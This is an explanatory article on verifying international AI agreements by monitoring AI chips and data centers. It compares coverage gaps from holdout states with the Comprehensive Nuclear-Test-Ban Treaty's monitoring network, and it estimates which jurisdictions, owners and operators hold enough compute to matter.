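# Holdout jurisdictions and incomplete data-center coverage in AI compute monitoring

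## What is AI compute monitoring, and why compare it with the nuclear test ban?

AI compute monitoring is a method, so far only proposed, for checking whether states comply with an international agreement on artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Each state would let others check how many AI chips it holds and what operators do with the large clusters. The agreement could require testing powerful models before release, require disclosing them, or ban training above a certain size.

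Those proposals mostly assume that the states with the chips will take part, and some may not. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) offers thirty years of experience with a similar problem. Its signatories built a worldwide monitoring network even though the treaty has never entered into force and some states have not built their stations. It is unclear how far that experience applies to AI chips.

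### Why chips

Developers of large AI models need data, algorithms and compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for monitoring compute largely because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are files that anyone with access can copy and carry out of a building. Large clusters are bulky enough to notice, and inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory. A seller can also refuse to ship a chip, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. The board adds that this ability to block sales makes compute contested, because some countries already restrict chip exports. Developers also cannot easily do without compute, and the amount used to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced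 AI chips, so a monitoring regime that starts at the factory needs the consent of few firms and governments.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, favors monitoring AI chips over monitoring the large amounts of electricity they draw, because electricity has too many other uses. Its scheme still uses power readings as supporting evidence, since a meter inside a data center can help show how hard the chips are working.

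Monitoring can track the chips, the buildings that house them, or both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking both but relying mainly on the chips. A secret data center may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training, in which separate sites work together on one model, let many modest buildings replace one large one.

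Compute is only a proxy for what the resulting model can do, which is what most agreements would be meant to address. Chips become faster and more plentiful each year, and better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, so any fixed limit becomes easier to violate. Baker and colleagues conclude that limits on a given capability probably cannot hold indefinitely. They think verification can keep the newest systems under oversight long enough for others to understand them and prepare defenses.

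### What a regime would do

Monitoring would start with owners of large clusters declaring what they hold, perhaps in a registry that lists individual chips. Inspectors would then visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that no one removes any. Scher and Thiergart judge that states could begin such inspections immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

Chips could also help verify their own location by answering signals from servers in several parts of the world. The delay in each reply would show the maximum distance between the chip and that server. This requires no visit to the host state, but it depends on a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. Someone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and current chips don't protect the key well enough against a well-resourced government.

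A monitor that knows where the chips are still needs telemetry to learn what they are doing. Telemetry is data that chips, data centers or sensors send automatically. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of it: security features in the chip that log its activity, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. Because the raw data could expose a company's models or a state's secrets, they propose processing it in secure equipment that releases little more than whether the rules were followed.

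The monitor can then check declared training runs against a training threshold, the size above which an agreement's duties or bans apply. A run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In what researchers call compute accounting, the operator logs what its chips did and the verifier tests the log, for instance by re-running a sample of the work on equipment both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

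Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Over a 30-day month, that gives 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator can account for 97% of the hours, the unexplained 3% could contain a training run of roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is well below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but just over thirty such data centers, each with the same gap, could together reach the threshold within the month if distributed training worked well enough. This is why Scher and Thiergart think monitors may have to watch fairly small sites, and they mention clusters of about 5,000 chips as possible contributors to a large run.

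A regime could also act before training starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body of a planned large training run, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notification before it grants access. That works only where the company is under a participating government's jurisdiction. The board notes that developers could get around some hardware checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

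These tools vary widely in readiness. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Most chip-based methods need years of development. The UN board found that experts disagree about whether hardware-based verification between rival states is even feasible. At one extreme, the estimate was two years and tens of millions of dollars; at the other, that it can't be done. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is sensible between cooperating states, but it would make an early regime depend most heavily on access, which an unwilling state can refuse.

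### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

A developer may lie about how it used its declared compute, for example by submitting the record of one training run to cover another. Or it may describe its work honestly and hope that nobody notices a breach, such as a missing safety test. The verifier therefore has to check that the declaration is accurate and then that the declared activity meets the rules.

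Checking for undeclared uses requires a different kind of evidence, because the verifier has to show that nothing is missing. A cheater might run undeclared work on a cluster the inspectors know about, which compute accounting should catch. Or it might use chips they don't know about, in a hidden facility, in an unlisted part of a known data center, or spread across many small sites under one actor's control.

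Baker and colleagues argue that the weakest of these checks roughly sets the strength of the whole regime. Say, purely for illustration, that inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time, and extra work on a known cluster equally often, but would find a secret cluster only 30% of the time. A rational violator builds the secret cluster. The regime's chance of detecting it is then about 30%, and better inspections at declared sites do not raise that figure. (The rule is approximate. A violator might spread small breaches over several routes, or find a secret cluster too expensive.)

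A holdout is a state or territory that declines to host monitoring, whether or not it has signed the agreement. It mainly hinders the search for undeclared uses. Inspectors can examine declared training runs in participating states just as well as before, but they cannot rule out a forbidden run elsewhere, because the holdout has declared nothing and admits no inspectors. They may know where its data centers are and still have no way to learn what the chips inside are doing.

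Two quantities describe the damage from gaps in monitoring. Coverage is the share of the world's AI compute that is monitored. The uncovered pool is the stock of unmonitored chips that one actor could use together for a single project. The uncovered pool can vary widely even when coverage stays the same. If a tenth of the world's chips are unmonitored, they are less dangerous for most purposes when spread among many unconnected owners than when controlled by one government.

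A holdout can also harm the states that join an agreement. Baker and colleagues say that an agreement needs commitments from all states that host large-scale compute, because a host state that stayed out could misuse its chips or rent them to a participant. They add that governments may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. A holdout could therefore weaken an agreement without running a prohibited model, because its rivals could not rule out that it had.

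Some uses of monitoring still work when coverage is incomplete. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers can skip or simplify some checks if they want to confirm only a narrower claim, such as what a particular cluster did. An agreement under which companies prove that they tested their declared models requires little more than that. A worldwide ban on large training runs requires much more, and the pool of uncovered compute becomes its central problem.

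### The record of the test ban

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organization preparing for the treaty's entry into force. The treaty is still not in force because it takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, which had nuclear technology during the negotiations, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

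The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, without waiting for the missing nine, and began to build the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, CTBTO had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories for particle analysis as meeting the technical requirements, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That makes 307 of 337 facilities, or 91%.

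| Station type | Planned | Certified | Started or under negotiation | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 2 | 3 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic (oceans) | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrasound (air) | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Radionuclide (radioactive traces) | 80 | 73 | 4 | 3 |
| All stations | 321 | 293 | 15 | 13 |

Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that CTBTO certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica on 5 October. That brings the number of certified stations to 308 if nothing else has changed since December.

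The CTBTO certified monitoring facilities quickly while host countries were willing. It certified its first facilities in 2000 and reached 300 in 2019. The remaining facilities posed the hardest logistical and political problems, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. The CTBTO certified seven more in the next six years.

The clearest gap is the 13 stations that nobody has started. CTBTO's table sorts them by type, not by host, but the Japanese website Hiroshima for Peace, reviewing 2019, reported that station building had lagged in China, Egypt and Iran, and in states outside the treaty, including Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. China has since had another infrasound station certified, in 2025. CTBTO (2025) also reported progress in several states that had previously done little or nothing, and credited political agreements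 and outreach. Refusal to host has therefore sometimes been temporary, though it can last a quarter of a century.

This list of laggards differs from the list of states that have not ratified the treaty, and the difference matters for any comparison with AI. The United States has not ratified, but with the station at Palmer it has completed the infrasound stations it agreed to provide. Russia withdrew its ratification but kept its equipment running. Robert Floyd, who heads CTBTO, told Chernenko in a Kommersant interview, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that all 32 facilities on Russian territory are certified and that Russia sends their data to Vienna. So two of the most important states that keep the treaty from entering into force are also among the largest contributors to its monitoring.

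In AI monitoring, the same distinction separates a holdout from a non-party, which is a state that has not joined the agreement. A state might let inspectors count its chips without joining, or join but bar them, so it adds to coverage only if it hosts monitoring.

Gaps in monitoring can also prolong the political deadlock. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Israel complained about stations in the Middle East that are unbuilt or provide no data. Israel called a robust verification system in the region one of its main considerations before ratifying. Whether or not this condition is sincere, Israel has used another state's refusal to host stations as a stated reason not to ratify.

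Although the network is incomplete, the CTBTO says it has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, the only ones any country has conducted this century. States still cannot use the treaty's most intrusive tool, on-site inspection, because they can request one only after the treaty enters into force. In 2026, about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia using a simulated nuclear test. Compute monitoring would rely on access to sites from the start, whereas the CTBT has never used on-site inspection outside exercises.

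### Three ways to lose coverage

The unbuilt stations illustrate a state's refusal to host monitoring. A state that refuses compute monitoring keeps its chips, and any work done on them, out of the register from the beginning. How much this matters depends on how many chips the state has. A holdout with a few hundred thousand AI chips has enough for frontier training, while one with a few hundred does not.

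Monitoring can lose coverage even if every original participant stays committed, because computing can move out of its reach. A developer may rent chips abroad, a company may build its next data center in a country outside the regime, or smugglers may divert chips before anyone registers them. The test ban offers less guidance here, because its monitoring stations detect explosions and do not have to track a commercial product that thousands of customers can use from another continent.

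Data can be withheld even inside the regime, when monitors know about a site and may have equipment there, but the readings stop or never start. Global Issues' *CTBTO's Verification System Thwarts Nuclear Tests* (2016) reported that some states, including Egypt and Iran, had either not completed their stations or did not allow them to send data to CTBTO. If AI chips stopped sending telemetry, monitors would be less able to check declared training or find undeclared work on the same cluster. They also might not be able to tell at first whether the cause was a fault or a decision to hide something. Under the test ban, CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* have the host state operate and maintain the station and transmit the data, so the government being monitored controls the connection and can withhold data.

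## Does a gap in data-center coverage work like a missing seismic station?

If a host state cuts off a seismic station, other stations can still record an explosion on its territory. They detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, even though the network was unfinished and analysts in Vienna had no data from the station nearest the test. But if a state cuts off telemetry from a data center, no other data center can supply the missing readings, which is the main reason to be careful about using the test ban as a model.

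### The North Korean test of 2006

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth in all directions, and the tester cannot stop them at the border. The waves weaken little with distance between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometers from the source, so stations outside a large country can monitor it for tests (US National Research Council, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2012).

North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it would conduct a nuclear test, and did so on 9 October. Only about 60% of the International Monitoring System's stations were in use, according to CTBTO's annual report, but more than twenty of its seismic stations detected the explosion, according to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*. Fourteen of them belonged to the primary network, which sends data continuously, according to *The Capability for Seismic Monitoring of the North Korean Test Site*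 (Kværna, Ringdal and Baadshaug, 2007). The closest of the fourteen was in Japan, 960 kilometers from the test, and the farthest was in South America, roughly 16,800 kilometers away. Others were in Finland (6,700 kilometers), Australia (6,800) and the western United States (8,900).

Governments received an automatic estimate of the time, place and size in less than two hours. Two days later, analysts issued a reviewed version that narrowed the likely area from 2,389 square kilometers to 880. The treaty limits on-site inspections to 1,000 square kilometers.

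Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, from the magnitude of its waves. The usual formula is m = A + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT and A depends on the rock. The CTBTO's data center measured a magnitude of 4.1 for the North Korean explosion. With A = 4.45, the value for a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, the yield is about 0.34 kilotons. With A = 4.25, the value for the Russian site at Novaya Zemlya, it is about 0.63 kilotons. The US Geological Survey's magnitude of 4.2 gives the range that Kværna, Ringdal and Baadshaug report, about 0.5 to 1 kiloton. The National Research Council puts North Korea among the regions where waves travel efficiently, which favors the lower estimates.

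The network's nearest station, an array of sensors in South Korea, was only 437 kilometers from the test. It recorded the explosion very clearly, but its data were not available from Vienna for that day. Kværna, Ringdal and Baadshaug later obtained the recording from a Korean institute and calculated how much the gap mattered, using two measures:

- The detection threshold is the smallest event that at least three stations would detect with 90% probability.
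- The monitoring threshold is the largest event that could have happened at the site without showing up in the data, at the same level of confidence.

Without the Korean array, the detection threshold was about magnitude 3.75 at the time of the test. It was about 3.8 on a day in November when the array was connected, so the array made almost no difference to that threshold. But it lowered the monitoring threshold by more than half a unit, from an average of about 3.0. Magnitude is logarithmic, so half a unit lower means a signal about three times weaker. Analysts could still detect the test without the array, but they were less able to rule out smaller ones.

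The seismic data showed an explosion, but only radioactive traces could show that it was nuclear. Missing stations mattered more for detecting those traces than for detecting the explosion. Ten of the forty planned stations for radioactive gases were running, and CTBTO notes that none was near North Korea. Confirmation came two weeks later, after the wind had carried xenon-133 to Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometers away by CTBTO's account.

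The test was also a fairly easy case for the analysts. North Korea had announced it, and the CTBTO acknowledged diverting staff and resources from other work to produce the results so quickly. The explosion was one of more than a hundred events in that day's bulletin, and its signal was only a little over twice as strong as the three-station rule required.

### Why gaps add up differently

The Korean array made little difference to detection because, under the three-station rule, the third most sensitive station for a given location sets the threshold there. Suppose four stations could detect events down to magnitudes of 2.5, 3.2, 3.7 and 3.8. The threshold is 3.7. If the most sensitive station fails, the fourth station moves up to third place and the threshold rises to 3.8.

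A seismic network can also be missing many stations and lose only a little sensitivity. In late 2007, 38 of the 50 planned primary stations were sending data. The National Research Council calculated that they had a 90% chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4 in Asia, which is about 90 tons of TNT in favorable rock. Adding the other twelve would have lowered the threshold by 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units, to roughly 55 to 70 tons.

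The calculations in a training run take place inside a data center's chips, and all the telemetry about them comes from the same building. A monitor in Canada can't use its own equipment to learn about a data center in another country. If the holdout's site has no monitor, only the site's capacity limits the size of a hidden run. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, however many other countries send telemetry.

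A coverage percentage therefore means something different in each regime. The test-ban network, with 91% of its facilities certified, still monitors the whole planet, though with somewhat less sensitivity in places. If a compute-monitoring regime covered 91% of a world stock of one million such chips, an actor who controlled the other 90,000 could use them to perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, even if everyone else complied fully.

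Some activity in a holdout does leave evidence elsewhere. If a developer splits a run between a holdout and a participating state, the participating site will have records of its share, though these may be hard to recognize. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites INTELLECT-1, which was trained at scattered sites that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Chip sellers' records could also show that a holdout has bought more hardware than it admits. Both kinds of evidence depend on the holdout doing business with participants, so a state that makes its own chips and trains its own models would leave neither.

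### Feature by feature

| Feature | Underground nuclear test | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Signal range | Waves cross borders and can reach stations on other continents | The computation sends no signal abroad; power use and heat show only that a site is active |
| Duration | A fraction of a second | Weeks or months |
| Evidence afterwards | Radioactive gas may seep out for weeks, in theory for more than 300 days | Logs and the finished model, which the operator can hide or delete |
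| Similar lawful activity | Earthquakes and mining blasts, which produce different or non-nuclear signals | Permitted training and scientific computing on the same chips |
| Mobility | The explosion site stays where it is | Owners can move chips, and customers can use them from abroad |
| Fixed threshold | The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, while detection improves over time | A limit in FLOP permits more capable models as algorithms improve |

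Compute monitoring's one advantage over seismic monitoring is that a training run lasts much longer than an explosion. If too many seismic stations are down when an explosion happens, they can't record its waves later. With a training run, observers have months to notice unusual power use or get an inspector to the site.

Inspectors need to arrive before a prohibited computation ends. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts data centers with nuclear facilities, where inspectors can measure uranium enrichment. At a data center, they would find no physical traces that distinguish prohibited computations from permitted ones. If a state refused inspectors for a year and then admitted them, they could count its chips but might learn almost nothing about what those chips had done that year.

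The resemblance to lawful activity is the harder problem. Seismologists must distinguish explosions from more than 600 earthquakes a day, but the two produce different signals. An explosion pushes outward and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake mostly shears the rock sideways. The South Korean array recorded an earthquake near the North Korean test site in 2002, and the earthquake's trace looks clearly different from that of the 2006 explosion.

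Nothing similar separates a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but it used data from inside cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even perfect software of this kind would show only that training was happening, not whether the agreement allowed it.

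A nuclear tester could also try to evade seismic monitoring by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity or hiding it among mining blasts. The National Research Council cites its earlier finding that both methods would be difficult and would carry a significant risk of detection except at very low yields. But the tester has to suppress a signal that would otherwise escape, while the operator of an unmonitored data center can conceal the purpose of its computation without doing anything.

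### The case for the analogy

A holdout's data centers can still be detected, because a cluster of thousands of chips needs a building, a large power supply, cooling and equipment from a few manufacturers. Ansari describes how infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, and how estimates of power use can be converted into rough FLOP counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says intelligence agencies probably already know where most large AI data centers are. Different kinds of evidence can overlap, much as seismic stations do, so if clouds block a satellite image, a construction permit or a chip order may show the same building.

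The analogy with seismic monitoring holds fairly well for finding large data centers but poorly for establishing their use. The National Research Council separates detecting a seismic event, locating it, identifying it as an explosion, and working out its size and who caused it. Outside evidence can be enough to detect and locate a large data center and roughly estimate its size. It usually isn't enough to identify what the data center is used for, because the building looks the same from outside whatever the chips are computing.

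The seismic comparison is even more useful for deciding what a known gap implies. The CTBTO calculates its network's detection threshold for the whole world every ten seconds, taking account of failed stations, lost connections and background noise. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets signatory states look up the result for any place and time. For example, it showed that the network was much less sensitive for several hours after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in July 2025. If one state accused another of a secret test during those hours, both could check what size of explosion the stations could have missed.

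A compute-monitoring regime could publish a similar figure for each holdout, namely the largest training run that its known chips could have completed since anyone last checked them. Governments could then debate a number and its margin of error without having to treat every gap as equally serious. But the figure would omit unknown chips, such as those in a hidden data center, whereas the seismic threshold applies everywhere, including places nobody suspects.

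Neither calculation can determine how much uncertainty governments should accept. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defense publication, describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments that no seismologist could have derived from the data. The talks on a comprehensive ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Compute negotiators may face the same choice over activities they cannot observe from outside.

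### Are nuclear safeguards or chemical inspections closer?

Compared with other arms-control agreements, the test ban can be monitored unusually well from outside a state's borders. Most inspectors have to go to the site. Under its nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) places cameras, seals and data links at declared facilities to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A camera in one enrichment plant provides no information about a plant in another country, so a country that refuses monitoring leaves the same kind of gap as it would in compute monitoring.

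The IAEA also shows that site-based monitoring can work on a large scale. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a lower figure of over 700 declared facilities, perhaps because it defines a facility more narrowly.

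Some of the agency's methods would suit chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the agency's inspectors examine seals to see whether anyone has moved nuclear material without declaring it, and a chip inspector would need to know something similar about chips. Ansari also borrows the agency's standard of security. Monitoring hardware does not have to withstand every attack by the host government, as long as an attack leaves evidence for inspectors to find.

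The comparison weakens once material leaves the declared site, because instruments can detect and measure uranium and plutonium by their radioactivity, and chips are not radioactive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, adds that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to a trained model that spreads once someone releases its files. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that no such measurement reveals in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for an agreement about dangerous capabilities, but it matters much less for one based on counting chips, because a chip count is a physical measurement.

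Chemical-weapons inspections offer a better model for dealing with companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had to involve an industry with legitimate business, as an AI inspectorate would. But its inspectors can look for a particular substance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They also find that states have not used their right to demand a challenge inspection when a great power protected the suspected violator. An inspection right that depends on one government accusing another may therefore be weakest against the most important AI states.

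Biological weapons may be the closest match for the problem of lawful look-alikes, and the comparison is discouraging. An article in War on the Rocks cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who note that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets. The article places AI clusters between biotechnology and missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognize.

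For holdouts, nuclear safeguards are the closest of these precedents, because they too have to account for equipment and material one site at a time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a hybrid, and propose a new organization modeled on the OPCW with a monitoring network inspired by the test ban's. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and voluntary telemetry. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to make an accusation.

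That would remove a political obstacle among participants. It would help less with a holdout, which would send no telemetry and could withhold its grid data. Export records and outside observation might still raise an alarm, but an automatic right to inspect would not bind a state that never agreed to it.

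## Which jurisdictions hold enough AI chips to matter?

The United States has most of the world's AI chips and China has the next largest share, so a refusal by either would leave many chips unmonitored. Other states are harder to rank because a chip's owner, operator and user may each come from a different country. For example, a data center in Malaysia can belong to American investors and serve a Chinese tenant. If Malaysia refused monitoring, the United States and China might each still have some legal authority over what happened inside the data center.

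The number of chips needed depends on the training threshold. Suppose again that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what an H100 achieves in practice. In six months, about 1,600 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ would take 16,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁷ would take 160,000. Many states probably have 1,600 such chips, but far fewer have 160,000 that one actor could use together.

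### Counting by location

The United States has received 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10%, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. That leaves about 18% for every other country. The estimate, released in October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production, so the Chinese share includes chips made in China.

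The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's data, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A registry that only counted chips would overstate China's share of computing power.

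Customs data show that a chip arrived, but not whether anyone installed it, retired it or sent it on. The exporting and importing countries' records can also differ. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. A jurisdiction such as Malaysia may therefore seem to hold chips that have already left.

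In an earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used known computing clusters instead of shipments and found about 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI notes that Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in conventional supercomputing, had only marginal shares by May 2025. Counting known clusters misses undisclosed ones. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who worked with Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because information about China's computing is scarce.

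A state with a small share of the world's compute can also matter. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimated that Chinese users had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of it rented abroad. The newsletter's figures for November imply about 6 million, with a fifth abroad. That leaves roughly 2 to 5 million inside China. If this is a tenth of the world's compute, the world has 20 to 50 million H100-equivalents, and a state with just 1% has 200,000 to 500,000, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. The calculation is crude, since ChinaTalk trusted its April figure only to within an order of magnitude, but a state could clearly be an important holdout with a share too small to make headlines.

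### Owners, operators and users

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This figure is close to the 72% share by location only by coincidence, since these companies often build data centers abroad and other owners have chips in the United States. A monitor that wanted records for most of the world's AI chips could start with these five companies, all based in the United States. If the US government refused to cooperate, the monitor could lose access to all five companies' records.

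AI chips are often used by someone other than their owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. The dataset's total for China covers chips sold to companies based there, which may not be state-owned, and excludes smuggled chips.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on operators, which it defines as those that run a data center or provide its cloud services. The study uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. Few projects publish their chip counts, so it uses investment value as a rough substitute for computing capacity.

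| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic companies (not US or Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies' share of the total value is 48% if they run none of the projects with unidentified operators, and 84% if they run all of them. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75%.

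The sample also omits much of the recent construction, because the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which may have favored projects that governments advertise. They also warn that some states deliberately underreport their computing, which makes the Chinese figures too low. The study is better evidence that American operators are common abroad than of their exact share.

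Chinese companies are the most important case of users who run their work in another country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the rented share rises to a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch tracks foreign sites that appear to have Chinese tenants. Three data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the compute at these sites, and most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. ChinaTalk infers who most of these tenants are and calls its numbers illustrative.

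If the customs estimate is right and China contains about 10% of the world's AI compute, renting would raise the share available to Chinese users to about 12.5%. That increase of about 2.5 percentage points depends heavily on one Malaysian state.

Compute can also be counted by the nationality of the developers who train the models. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute of notable models in an Epoch database and finds that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all of it. On this count, another country is an important holdout today only if it hosts the work of American or Chinese developers.

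| Basis of the count | States whose refusal would cost most |
|---|---|
| Location | The United States, then China, then hosts of large clusters such as Malaysia |
| Owner | The United States, by a wide margin |
| Operator | The United States, then states where foreign companies run little, such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa |
| User | The United States and China, along with Malaysia and Indonesia as hosts of rented clusters |
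| Developer | The United States and China |

This table includes India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa because Richardson and colleagues found that such countries had more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. If one of those governments refused, neither the United States nor China would have an obvious company to contact.

### Legal authority when the host refuses

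A state can claim authority over a data center because the data center is on its territory or because one of its companies operates it. If the host country refuses to take part in monitoring, the operator's home government could still order the company to keep records of its customers, check what they say about their use of compute, and cut off those who break the rules.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim authority on one basis or the other over about 76% of the world's compute. They start with 54%, an industry estimate of the share located in the United States, and add 48% of the remaining 46%. Using the 56% share for AI projects instead gives 80%. Epoch's newer estimate would give about 82%, which is 72% plus 56% of the 18% outside both the United States and China. These totals are rough because they combine measures of different things, but they suggest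 that American authority reaches well beyond American territory.

A host could contest that authority by forbidding the operator to send records abroad, which would leave the company with contradictory orders from two governments. It could also take over the site or require a local operator. Richardson and colleagues say that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements, and that the United States would probably have to negotiate with host states. They cite as precedents American and Chinese laws that require companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A host might resist continuous telemetry from a whole cluster more strongly than requests for stored data, which are narrower.

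The operator's home state can demand logs from the company's headquarters, but it cannot send inspectors into another country to count chips or look for tampering. The monitor would therefore have to rely on the operator's account of what is in the building. That may be acceptable when the operator has no stake in the training run, but it is much less reassuring when the operator is also the developer.

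The US government also has leverage over data centers that no American company runs, because most of them need American chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project whose processors they could identify. The Commerce Department used this leverage in a rule of 16 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The department treats a data center as a possible violator if its operator does not answer questions about its customers. Less formal pressure can also work. Early in November, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

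All this authority belongs to the United States, so an international monitor would benefit only if the US government shared what it learned. Conversely, if the United States refused monitoring and a European host country accepted it, the host could use its territorial authority to admit inspectors to an American-run data center. The US government might then order the operator not to cooperate.

### Three kinds of holdout

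A refusal by the United States or China would be the most damaging. Coverage could not rise much above 28% of the compute supplied since 2022 without the United States, but could still reach 90% without China. That would leave Chinese developers with 2 to 5 million uncovered H100-equivalents, which could in theory perform 1 to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months. In practice, those chips are divided among many companies and are not all in one place. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Outside governments also have few ways to press either country, particularly China as it makes more of its own chips.

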